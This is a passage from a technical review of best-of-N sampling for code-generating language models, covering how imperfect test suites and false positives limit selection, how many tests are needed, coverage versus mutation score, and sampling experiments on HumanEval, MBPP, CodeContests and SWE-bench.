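The divergence does not depend on N, the number of candidates the system draws. On the easier task, where s = 0.145, it is 1.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for any N.

The result changes slightly if the system returns a failing candidate when nothing passes. Selection pressure then rises with N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a passing program, but it still cannot exceed log(1/s). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work through an example that matches this case with s = 1/2. The exact divergence is log 2 − h(1/2^N), where h is the binary entropy function. The entropy term goes to zero as N grows, so the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, but never exceeds it.

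When scores have no ties and the system always takes the highest, there is no such limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n for n samples. The bound keeps growing with n, from 3.6 nats at 100 samples to 8.2 at 10,000.

The difference matters for rare programs that exploit a weakness in the tests. Suppose the model writes such a program once in a million draws. A filter with s = 0.145 makes it at most 1/s ≈ 7 times as likely, so the system returns it in at most 7 runs per million. If the program has the highest possible score and no other program matches it, a system that selects the top-scoring sample returns it in 63% of runs when N is a million.

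A bound on the divergence does not guarantee quality. If a model never solves a task but one in a million of its programs passes the tests, the pass rate s is 10⁻⁶, log(1/s) is 13.8 nats, and every accepted program is wrong. The bound shows only that filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted programs unchanged.

### Why more attempts can lose value across tasks

So far a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In practice it may do more harm, for example by putting a bug into working software. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a false positive is worth −C, and returning nothing is worth 0. On one task with known rates, every accepted program has the same expected value. The system should keep sampling until something passes if that value is positive, and should not start if it is negative. A limit on the number of attempts makes sense only if the resources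 used for sampling matter or the task's difficulty is unknown.

Stroebl and colleagues model a system that cannot distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The language model's single-sample accuracy is r₁ on easy tasks and r₂ on hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the values given earlier are r₁ = 0.87, r₂ = 0.13 and a soundness of 0.75. In this setup, 58% of tasks are easy, every correct program passes the tests, and computing time carries no penalty.

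A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. An easy task produces a rejected candidate with probability 0.13 × 0.75 = 0.0975, and a hard task with probability 0.87 × 0.75 = 0.6525. Before the first attempt the chance that the task is hard is 42%. After one rejection it is

0.42 × 0.6525 / (0.42 × 0.6525 + 0.58 × 0.0975) = 83%.

Each further rejection multiplies the two weights by 0.6525 and 0.0975. On every attempt, the chance of accepting a correct program is the average of r₁ and r₂, using the current weights. The chance of accepting a wrong one is the average of (1 − r₁) × 0.25 and (1 − r₂) × 0.25, using the same weights.

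| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a correct acceptance | Chance of a false acceptance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The tests and the model stay the same, but the numbers get worse because the system finishes easy tasks early. If it is still sampling after two rejections, it is almost certainly working on a hard task.

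Another attempt is worthwhile if the ratio in the last column, the chance of a correct acceptance divided by the chance of a false one, is greater than C. The ratio falls with every rejection, so the system should stop before the first attempt that doesn't meet this condition. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, C is 1. The best limit is then two attempts, because the ratio is 1.4 for the second attempt and 0.72 for the third.

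| Cost of a false positive | Best number of attempts | Expected value at the best number | Expected value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −2.12 |

These values weight each attempt by the chance that the system reaches it. Stroebl and colleagues' printed formula mistakenly calculates that weight from the updated probabilities of easy and hard tasks instead of the original ones. The error changes the size of each term but not its sign, so it does not affect the best number of attempts.

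Stroebl and colleagues conclude that the best number of samples is finite and very low even when computation is free. The model supports this only when false positives are harmful enough. If the harm from a false positive is less than 0.60 times the benefit of a correct program, more sampling always helps. At a ratio of 0.7, the best limit is three attempts, but sampling without limit loses less than 0.01. At a ratio of 2, it loses more than half of the value. Stroebl and colleagues do not claim to know the ratio in practice, but they note that in security-critical software the harm may far exceed the benefit.

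Even in this model, the share of tasks with a correct program rises from 56% to 72% as the limit on attempts goes from one to infinity, and the share with a wrong program rises from 11% to 28%. The expected value falls because, after the first few attempts, most newly accepted programs are wrong.

A limit on attempts is a crude substitute for knowing which tasks are hard. With the cost set at 1, a system that knew this would sample without limit on easy tasks and skip hard ones, which would raise the expected value from 0.47 to 0.54.

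*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematical reasoning. It proves that when an imperfect checker first accepts an answer only after N attempts, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted rises with N. When human experts re-marked a random sample of accepted answers, the share of wrong ones did rise with the number of attempts needed. Language models that marked the answers underestimated this share.

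### Choosing the highest score

A system that ranks candidates by score behaves differently, because N affects which of the accepted programs it prefers. Iyengar derives the chance of success for this kind of selection too. If scores have no ties, it is

P_N = N·p·E[H(Y)^(N−1)].

Y is the score of a randomly chosen correct program, H(Y) is the chance that a new candidate scores below it, and E is the average over correct programs. Any of the N candidates could win. Each is correct with probability p, and a correct candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower.

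At each possible score, some share of the candidates with that score are correct. The success rate is the average of this share at the winning score, and the winning score goes up as N grows. So success can fall as N grows only if, somewhere on the scale, programs with higher scores are less likely to be correct than programs with lower ones.

Test-suite scores come in steps, such as nine or ten tests passed out of ten, so ties are common. Iyengar shows that for such scores, as samples grow, the chance of selecting a correct program approaches the share of correct programs among those with the highest score that candidates ever reach. If the tests contain no mistakes, that score is a full pass, and the limit equals the precision ceiling for a filter.

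Mistaken tests can make the success rate fall as samples grow. In an invented example, one of ten tests has the wrong expected output. Correct programs make up 30% of candidates and pass the other nine tests. Another 2% make the same mistake as the faulty test and pass all ten, and the remaining 68% pass eight or fewer. The system returns a correct program if it draws at least one correct candidate and none of the 2%, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N for N samples. Success is 30% with one sample, peaks at 81% with eight, and drops to 13% with 100. A filter that required candidates to pass all ten tests would do worse, since it would reject every correct program.

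Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same problem for reward models, which are trained to give answers numerical scores. They treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With many samples, the result depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers, because both top answers come from there.

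The clearest case is the one where both sets of scores follow normal distributions. Let correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m), so for large m the spread matters more than the mean. For small N the mean decides. With two candidates, the choice matters only if exactly one of them is correct, so a second sample helps if the correct answer outscores the wrong one more than half the time. For normal distributions this requires μ_c > μ_w. The two conditions together give four patterns:

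| | Correct scores have the wider spread | Wrong scores have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct scores have the higher mean** | Success rises towards 100% | Success rises, then falls towards 0 |
| **Wrong scores have the higher mean** | Success falls, then rises towards 100% | Success falls towards 0 |

Where success rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two expected maxima equal, which gives

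n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

n* only approximates the best number of samples, and it is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A system could therefore do well in tests with a few hundred samples and still eventually get worse as more are added.

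Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, the success rate approaches 100% more slowly than true pass@N does. Yano and colleagues find that for normally distributed scores, the remaining error shrinks roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect selector it shrinks exponentially.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, mostly in mathematics but also from CodeContests. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a wider spread. This combination leads to a rise and then a fall, and some of the measured curves do turn down. But the theory assumes continuous scores, and the turning-point formula also assumes normal distributions. Test-suite scores have a maximum and many ties, so Iyengar's result for stepped scores is the better guide to ranking by tests.

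Taking the highest score can work as well as filtering, or better. In Iyengar's comparison on SWE-bench patches scored by a language model, it did at least as well as every fixed threshold tested, and it beat them all when there were two or more patches to choose from. Filtering did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it reached 46% to 49% with a single call to a language-model judge, while taking the highest combined score from several models reached about 43%. Other theoretical work supports filtering as a safeguard. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a result that taking the highest score may not improve answers as N grows if the model gives good answers too little probability, and that a form of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates, reduces the problem.

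Selection by agreement has a different limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote succeeds if the most common answer is correct, whatever else the model can produce. On a single task, the success rate therefore approaches 100% or 0% as N grows, unless two answers tie as the most common. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar reports that majority voting over samples from Llama 3 8B stays near 43% while true pass@N reaches 98%.

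### Are candidates independent and error rates fixed?

The success formula assumes that a task's candidates are independent draws with the same p, τ and f. Iyengar warns that near-identical answers could break this assumption, especially when N is large. But if a system sends the same prompt each time and samples with fresh random numbers, the draws are independent even if half of them are the same program, just as rolls of a loaded die can be independent. Repeated programs are a sign that a few outcomes are very likely, which p and f already reflect.

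Candidates are not independent when one influences another, as when a system shows the model its failed attempts and asks for a correction, or asks for several different solutions in one response. The formula also stops applying if the system removes duplicates before picking at random, because a correct program that the model wrote 50 times then counts only once, the same as a wrong program it wrote once. As N grows, the pool includes more rare wrong programs, and the chance of picking a correct one may fall.

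The more common mistake is to apply the formula to a whole benchmark using one average p. Llama 3 8B solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the rate measured on each problem, Iyengar calculates 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Calculating the chance of success for each task and then averaging avoids this mistake.

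Some researchers instead correct for this by treating the attempts as a smaller number of independent ones. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb in which k attempts, whose successes have pairwise correlation ρ, count as about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts. In the MATH example, ten attempts count as about three, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.26. At that ρ, the rule implies that even an unlimited number of attempts would count as no more than four, and that true pass@N never exceeds about 70%. The measured figure reaches 98%, so the rule, which *UpSkill* itself calls crude, fails when N is large.

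False positive rates also differ between tasks, which can change the ceiling considerably. Iyengar found that the public tests for CodeContests accept no wrong programs on most tasks but a large share of them on a few. Suppose p is 0.1 on each of ten tasks, and f is 0 on nine of them and 0.5 on the tenth. The ceiling is then 100% on the nine tasks and 18% on the tenth, for an average of 92%. If f were instead 0.05 on every task, which is the same average rate, the ceiling would be 69%. The same average rate therefore does less harm when it is concentrated in a few badly tested tasks, though those tasks then account for all of the wrong programs selected.

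Predictions based on average error rates can also be too optimistic. Iyengar used language-model judges' average error rates on GPQA to predict how much a majority of nine verdicts would improve results over a single verdict. With 64 samples, the predicted gain was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, which the average rates did not capture. Using each question's own rates gave a predicted gain of 4.6 points.

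The rates also change with the model's settings and, as the re-tests of HumanEval showed, with the model itself. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar measured false positive rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's accuracy and its false positive rate. A rate measured with a weak model will therefore give too high a ceiling for a stronger one. For a task that the stronger model solves half the time, a false positive rate of 1.5% gives a ceiling of 99%, and a rate of 31% gives 76%. Raising the temperature as N grows, which Chen and colleagues found useful for Codex, changes the mix of programs and therefore both p and f.

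Iyengar tested how well the formula predicts real results when p and f vary by task. He estimated their distributions from 8 to 64 samples per task and forecast success for larger N. The average error was 2.1 points on CodeContests, for up to 8,192 samples, and 1.7 points on HumanEval, for up to about 128. Extending a fitted power-law curve gave errors of 2.8 and 2.1 points. The formula was slightly more accurate, but two points is a sizeable error on CodeContests, where success was about 3% to 16% in his tests with budgets equivalent to 4 to 256 small-model samples.

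## How many tests a given number of samples requires, in theory

The success formula treats the false positive rate as fixed, but a tester can lower it by adding tests. The number of tests, M, needs to grow only with the logarithm of N if the returned program may fail on a small share of inputs. If the program has to be correct on every input, M may have to grow in proportion to N, or faster.

### When rare failures are acceptable

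Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a bound for choosing from a finite set of prediction rules using training examples. They do not discuss program testing, but the proof also applies to it if each candidate program is treated as a rule and each test as an example.

Suppose a tester draws M inputs independently from some distribution and knows the right output for each. A candidate that fails on more than a share ε of inputs from that distribution passes all M tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^M, which is at most e^(−εM). The chance that at least one of N such candidates passes is no more than the sum of their separate chances, N·e^(−εM). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

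ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / M.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes the suite fails on at most this share of inputs. The values below were calculated from the formula with δ = 0.05 and test counts close to the averages for HumanEval and HumanEval+; they are not from the textbook.

| Tests | Bound for 1 candidate | Bound for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| 764 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

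No program can fail on more than 100% of inputs, so a bound of 1.24 on the failure rate gives no information. Using (1 − ε)^M directly instead of the exponential approximation lowers the bound to 0.71, which is only slightly more useful.

The required number of tests grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. Under the formula, keeping ε at 1% takes about 300 tests for one candidate, 760 for 100, 1,220 for 10,000 and 1,680 for a million. Each tenfold increase in N adds 230 tests.

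The guarantee assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently. Hand-written tests are not, and neither are inputs that EvalPlus makes by mutating earlier ones. The draws can come from different distributions, such as short lists for some tests and long lists for others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a version of the bound for this case in an exercise, with ε referring to the average of the distributions. But the bound covers only the kinds of input that the tester draws. The `int()` program for the positive-numbers task never fails on a list of integers, so it would pass a million random integer lists, and the resulting tiny ε would not cover its failures on other inputs.

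The set of candidates must also not depend on the tests. If a system shows the model its failed tests and asks for a revision, the model can fit its program to them, so N must include every program the model might have written. There are 2^8000 possible texts of 1,000 bytes, and the formula requires about 555,000 tests for that many candidates at ε = 1%.

### When the program has to be correct

A program that fails on 0.5% of inputs is acceptable at ε = 1%, but it is still wrong. A number of tests that grows logarithmically with M would be enough to exclude such programs only if every wrong program failed on at least some fixed share of inputs.

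Let d be a wrong program's detection chance, the probability that one randomly drawn test exposes it. The program passes M tests with probability (1 − d)^M, and the suite's false positive rate f is the average of this over all the wrong programs that the model writes. A convenient assumption is that d follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more wrong programs have a detection chance close to zero. For large M, the average is approximately

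f ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · M^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Iyengar proves the same limit for another quantity, the share of tasks on which all N samples fail when solve rates vary between tasks. The integral is identical if detection chances replace solve rates and tests replace samples. Only the shape of the distribution near zero determines the exponent, so the result does not require an exact Beta distribution.

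M must therefore grow as N^(1/α) to bring f down to 1/N. The table gives the number of tests needed for four invented populations of wrong programs. In all four, a single test catches half of the programs on average.

| Detection chances | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Beta(2, 2), mostly near the middle | 6 | 22 | 75 |
| Beta(1, 1), spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
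| Beta(½, ½), mostly near 0 or 1 | 32 | about 3,200 | about 318,000 |

The requirements differ so much because the first tests remove the programs that are easy to catch. If the wrong programs' chances of failing a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first test catches half of them. After nine tests, the next one catches only 1 in 11 of those that remain, and after 99 tests, only 1 in 101.

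Real bugs vary widely in the share of tests that expose them. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, studied 231 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, each with a large pool of tests. In four examples, the share of tests that exposed the bug was 42%, 2.0%, 0.38% and 0.01%. Six tests picked at random would catch the first bug 96% of the time, the second 11% of the time and the last less than 0.1% of the time. For about 30% of the 231 bugs, only one test in the pool exposed it.

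Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence for contest programs in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems with 200 wrong human submissions each. Language models read a problem and write test inputs for it, without seeing the submissions. Two experienced competitors did the same for 20 of the problems. The first three rows of the table show the share of wrong submissions that no test caught, calculated from the published results. The last row shows what that share would have been if every submission had been equally easy to catch.

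| Who wrote the tests | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 43.8% | 14.3% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.2% | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 32.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Equal detectability, starting from Qwen3-32B's first test | 49.2% | 2.9% | 0.08% | below 0.0001% |

As the number of tests M rises from 5 to 20, the uncaught share falls roughly as M^(−1.0) for Qwen3-32B and M^(−0.35) for GPT-4.1. If those trends continued, halving the false positive rate would take twice as many tests from Qwen3-32B and about seven times as many from GPT-4.1. These exponents are rough because each comes from only two points, and Yang and colleagues report that the scores vary between runs. A model that keeps writing similar inputs would also produce a slow decline, even if the submissions were equally easy to catch. Either way, more tests from that model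 add little.

### The 1/N rule for hard tasks

How low the false positive rate must be depends on which tasks the extra samples are meant to solve. Doubling the number of samples from N to 2N raises the chance that at least one is correct by (1 − p)^N − (1 − p)^(2N), where p is the model's single-sample accuracy on the task. This gain is largest, at 25 percentage points, when p is about 0.7/N. It is small when p is much higher, because the first N samples almost always include a correct program, and when p is much lower, because even 2N samples rarely do. The extra samples therefore mostly solve tasks where p is near 1/N.

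On a task with p = 1/N, the N candidates include one correct program on average, and about N·f wrong ones pass the tests. If every correct program passes, the success formula gives these results for large N.

| False positive rate | Chance of returning a correct program |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1/N | 61% |
| 1/N | 43% |
| 10/N | 9% |

The suite therefore helps on these tasks only if its false positive rate is around 1/N or lower. At 1,000 samples, it can accept no more than about one wrong program in a thousand. Few measured rates are that low. The original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, which by this rule is low enough for about three samples. CodeContests+ with the CodeHacker inputs accepted 3.7% of wrong human submissions, low enough for about 27. Both rates are averages, so suites for individual tasks may support far more samples or fewer.

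Iyengar's bound on the damage from false positives, N·f(1 − p) for a single task, also applies to a whole benchmark. If a system picks at random among accepted programs, its average success rate across tasks is at most N·E[f] below true pass@N, where E[f] is the mean false positive rate and pass@N is calculated with each task's solve rate reduced from p to τp.

The proof compares two test suites that give the same verdicts on correct programs. One suite also rejects every wrong program, while the other is imperfect. If the imperfect suite accepts none of the wrong candidates, selecting with either suite returns the same program.

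A mean false positive rate of 0.01/N therefore guarantees a loss of no more than one percentage point. With evenly spread detection chances and 100 samples, 99 tests reduce the rate to 1/N, but reducing it to 0.01/N takes 9,999 tests.

The guarantee is sufficient but not always necessary. In the earlier example, one task in ten has a false positive rate of 0.5 and the rest have none. With 100 samples, N·E[f] is 5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The real loss is at most ten percentage points, because only a tenth of the tasks have false positives. In such a benchmark, adding tests to the worst-tested tasks would help more than spreading the same number evenly.

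Iyengar also proves that if both the true and false positive rates are at least f₀ on every task, average success after N samples is at least a fraction 1 − (1 − f₀)^N of its ceiling. When f₀ is 1%, 300 samples bring success to at least 95% of the ceiling, so drawing thousands more can add at most the remaining 5%.

### Test coverage and mutation score

None of these results measures how strong a particular suite is. The false positive rate is hard to measure directly, so developers often rely on test coverage. Line or statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch or decision coverage is the share of its branches. The body of the `int()` program is one line. A single list with one positive and one negative integer runs that whole line and makes its condition both true and false, but doesn't expose the mistake.

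In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested the link between coverage and effectiveness on five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 suites by picking tests at random from each project's collection, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). They measured three kinds of coverage, including one similar to what US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software.

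Inozemtseva and Holmes measured a suite's effectiveness by its mutation score, the share of mutants (copies of the program with one small change each) that it catches. Some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can catch them, so they excluded every mutant that the project's full suite missed. This removed up to 35% of a project's mutants, probably including some that did change the program's behavior.

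Across suites of all sizes, coverage and mutation score ranked the suites in much the same order. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites with the same number of tests, it was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from 0.85 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Much of the apparent value of coverage came from larger suites both running more code and catching more bugs. The stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage.

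Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared test suites across many open-source projects, because a developer usually has one suite to judge rather than several for the same program. Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than block, branch or path coverage did.

Gopinath and Holmes later worked with Chen and others on the 2020 study of Defects4J, which criticised fixing the number of tests. They argue that developers do not write tests by picking them at random up to a set number, and that coverage and suite size are too closely linked for a correlation to separate their effects. They also identify a statistical problem with recording only whether a suite finds a particular bug. If 90% of suites find it, the Pearson correlation between that result and a normally distributed score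 cannot exceed 0.58, however strong the relationship. This problem applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used a rank correlation and measured the share of mutants each suite caught.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues instead built suites step by step. They picked tests at random and kept each one that ran code no earlier test had run or, in a separate trial, caught a mutant no earlier test had caught. For suites of equal size, selection by coverage found real bugs at least as often as selection by mutants until no test could add coverage, and both did better than random selection. After that point, selection by mutants could still find useful tests, and the most effective method used coverage first and mutants afterwards. When the researchers cut existing suites down, suites that caught all the same mutants as before usually still found the real bug, while suites that only kept their coverage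 often missed the bug.

When EvalPlus reduced HumanEval+, tests chosen for detecting mutants exposed more of GPT-4's wrong programs than tests chosen for branch coverage, which fits this pattern. When selecting among many candidates, coverage is therefore useful mainly for finding code that no test runs. High coverage does not show that f is near 1/N. A high mutation score is better evidence, but it measures how well the tests detect small edits to a correct program. Changing a constant or negating a condition in a correct solution to the positive-numbers task would never produce the `int()` mistake.

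### Exposure of known wrong programs

A more direct measure is the share of known wrong programs that a suite catches, as in the classifier studies of contest suites. The share it misses is a false positive rate that can be used directly in the formulas above.

It also distinguishes test suites that coverage cannot. Yang and colleagues note that on TestEval, which scores generated tests by line and branch coverage on LeetCode problems, even a model with 6.7 billion parameters scores above 90%, and the best models approach 100%. In TestCase-Eval's second task, a model sees one wrong program and gets one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. The best of the 19 models, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time, and human experts succeeded 93.3% of the time. The choice of measure does not explain the whole gap between the models' scores on the two benchmarks, because TestCase-Eval's Codeforces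 problems are harder than LeetCode's. Newer models also do better at similar work. In CodeHacker, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of its target programs.

The exposure rate also depends on the kind of fault. Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow. A suite with a high exposure rate on wrong answers may therefore still accept slow programs.

Showing that a test suite is strong enough to select from a large number of candidates, N, takes many wrong programs. If the suite rejects all of K randomly chosen wrong programs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1/N therefore takes about 3N wrong programs for the task, or 3,000 if the system draws 1,000 candidates. The 200 submissions per problem in TestCase-Eval could show that a suite is strong enough for at most about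 67 candidates, and only if the system's own candidates contained the same kinds of mistake.

The pass rate among the candidates gives a rough upper limit on f without a reference suite. The share of candidates that pass is at least f(1 − p), so on a hard task, where p is small, f cannot be much higher than the pass rate. If 2 of 10,000 candidates pass, f is probably below 0.1%. The same pass rate could come from a model that solves the task once in 5,000 attempts or from a suite that passes one wrong program in 5,000, so it does not show whether those two programs are correct.

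## Sampling experiments with human-written tests

The success formula predicts that, with a fixed suite, success levels off as N grows, often well below true pass@N. Researchers have tested this by sampling many programs per task, keeping the tests fixed, and changing either N or the model. The results depend heavily on how they judge the selected programs. If they use the same suite to select and judge programs, every false positive counts as a success.

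### Growth in pass@N up to 10,000 samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far repeated sampling can raise measured pass@N. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a very small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks the results fitted a curve of the form

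c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where c is pass@k and a and b are negative constants that differ between models and tasks. The growth isn't guaranteed. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues think saw less code in training, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

Some of the gains were large enough for a weak model to solve more problems than a strong one. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix changes a single file, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling from a weak model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

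These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. A working system would match them only if it had the same tests and those tests had no errors. Brown and colleagues discuss two kinds of error they found.

The tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems were flaky, meaning they gave different verdicts on the same patch in different runs. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes sort the items, but some of the model's patches do not, and these pass only when the items come out in the expected order. Repeated sampling makes a lucky pass more likely. A faulty patch that passes 5% of the time has a 92% chance of passing at least once if the model writes it 50 times. Removing the affected problems had little effect on the overall results.

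The tests also rejected correct programs. On 35 of the 122 CodeContests test problems with Python solutions, at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct failed its tests. When a problem allows several right answers, more samples help partly because one of them may happen to print the answer that the tests expect.

### Selecting with one suite and judging with another

In a study released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judged them with the larger EvalPlus suites. The models ranged from CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For most models they had 200 samples per HumanEval task, but they drew 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced nothing that passed. On MBPP they used 50 samples per task.

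Before analysing the results, they removed tasks on which the suites seemed unreliable:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the start | 164 | 399 |
| Broken tasks that the EvalPlus team had already removed | – | 21 |
| Every program that passed the original tests failed the added ones | – | 28 |
| Some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones | 14 | 29 |
| Tasks analysed | 150 | 321 |

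On the 28 MBPP tasks where every accepted program failed, the main cause was a bug in how the larger suite compared very large numbers. Removing these tasks was reasonable, but the removal rule would also exclude a task on which every model made the same real mistake, which is the worst kind of false positive. Stroebl and colleagues report that including the 14 and 29 tasks in the last category did not change the results significantly.

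They estimated each model's success with unlimited samples by calculating the share of passing programs that were correct on each task, then averaging over tasks. This limit rose roughly linearly with single-sample accuracy. In many cases it was below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample, so the weaker model could not have matched GPT-4o however many programs it generated. The comparison assumes the system returns any passing program. A system that chose among the passing programs differently could do better or worse.

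The gap came largely from badly tested tasks. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. Stroebl and colleagues found a stronger relationship between ability and the limit on these tasks alone.

The limit is uncertain for the weakest models because on some tasks none of their samples passed, which left no accepted programs to check. Even with 1,000 samples per task, Command Light had no passing sample on a substantial share of tasks. Stroebl and colleagues give a lower bound on the limit by assuming that every program accepted on those tasks would be wrong, and an upper bound by assuming that every one would be right.

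They also argue that if the EvalPlus tests miss some wrong programs, the true gaps are even larger. That is correct for the gap between a model's measured and true accuracy, since stricter judging can only reveal more errors. It doesn't necessarily hold for the gap between the weaker model's limit and GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, because a stricter judge would lower both and could lower GPT-4o's by more.

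Each HumanEval or MBPP task requires one short function, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact limits are weak evidence about current models or larger programs. Stroebl and colleagues also did not check whether the models had seen the standard tests during training. Having seen them might have helped wrong programs pass.

### When false positives do harm

In a separate experiment, Stroebl and colleagues measured how the value of sampling changes with the number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost a fixed number of points, and a task on which nothing passed scored zero. They set the loss at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points and allowed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task. To reduce the effect of luck, they averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of each task's 200 samples.

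If accepting a wrong program loses C points, accepting more programs raises the average score only if more than C/(1 + C) of them are correct. This threshold is 50% for a loss of 1, 80% for a loss of 4 and 89% for a loss of 8. Programs that passed on a later attempt were more often wrong because the easy tasks were finished early, as the model with easy and hard tasks predicts. Eventually the share of newly accepted programs that were correct dropped below the threshold, and the average score began to fall.

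With a penalty of 4 points for a false positive, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Code Llama. More attempts never lowered the score when there was no penalty, but when the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempt. GPT-4o's curves were almost flat because it solved most tasks on the first attempt and gained little from more.

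The low limits do not apply equally to every model, even with the same tests. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models it rose much more slowly, so at small losses their best number of attempts was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason. These models' accuracy may vary more gradually from task to task, so a few failed attempts would separate easy tasks from hard ones less cleanly.

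### The faults in accepted programs

Stroebl and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen false positives, five from each benchmark, to see what kinds of mistake the original tests miss. Most mishandled unusual inputs or had faulty logic, like the program that turned fractions into integers. A Code Llama program for sorting number words such as "three" and "one" kept only one copy of any repeated word. A Llama 3.1 8B program meant to count pairs of numbers counted identical pairs only once. The other kind of mistake was running too slowly on the larger inputs.

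In some of the examples, the program is less clearly wrong. One MBPP task asks for all words of at least four characters in a text. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that splits the text at spaces and keeps the long pieces. The text in one of the added tests ends with "long." and the program returns that word with the full stop attached, while the expected answer omits it. Another task asks for the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list, and the program returns the difference without its sign. A user might accept either program, but both fail the larger suite.

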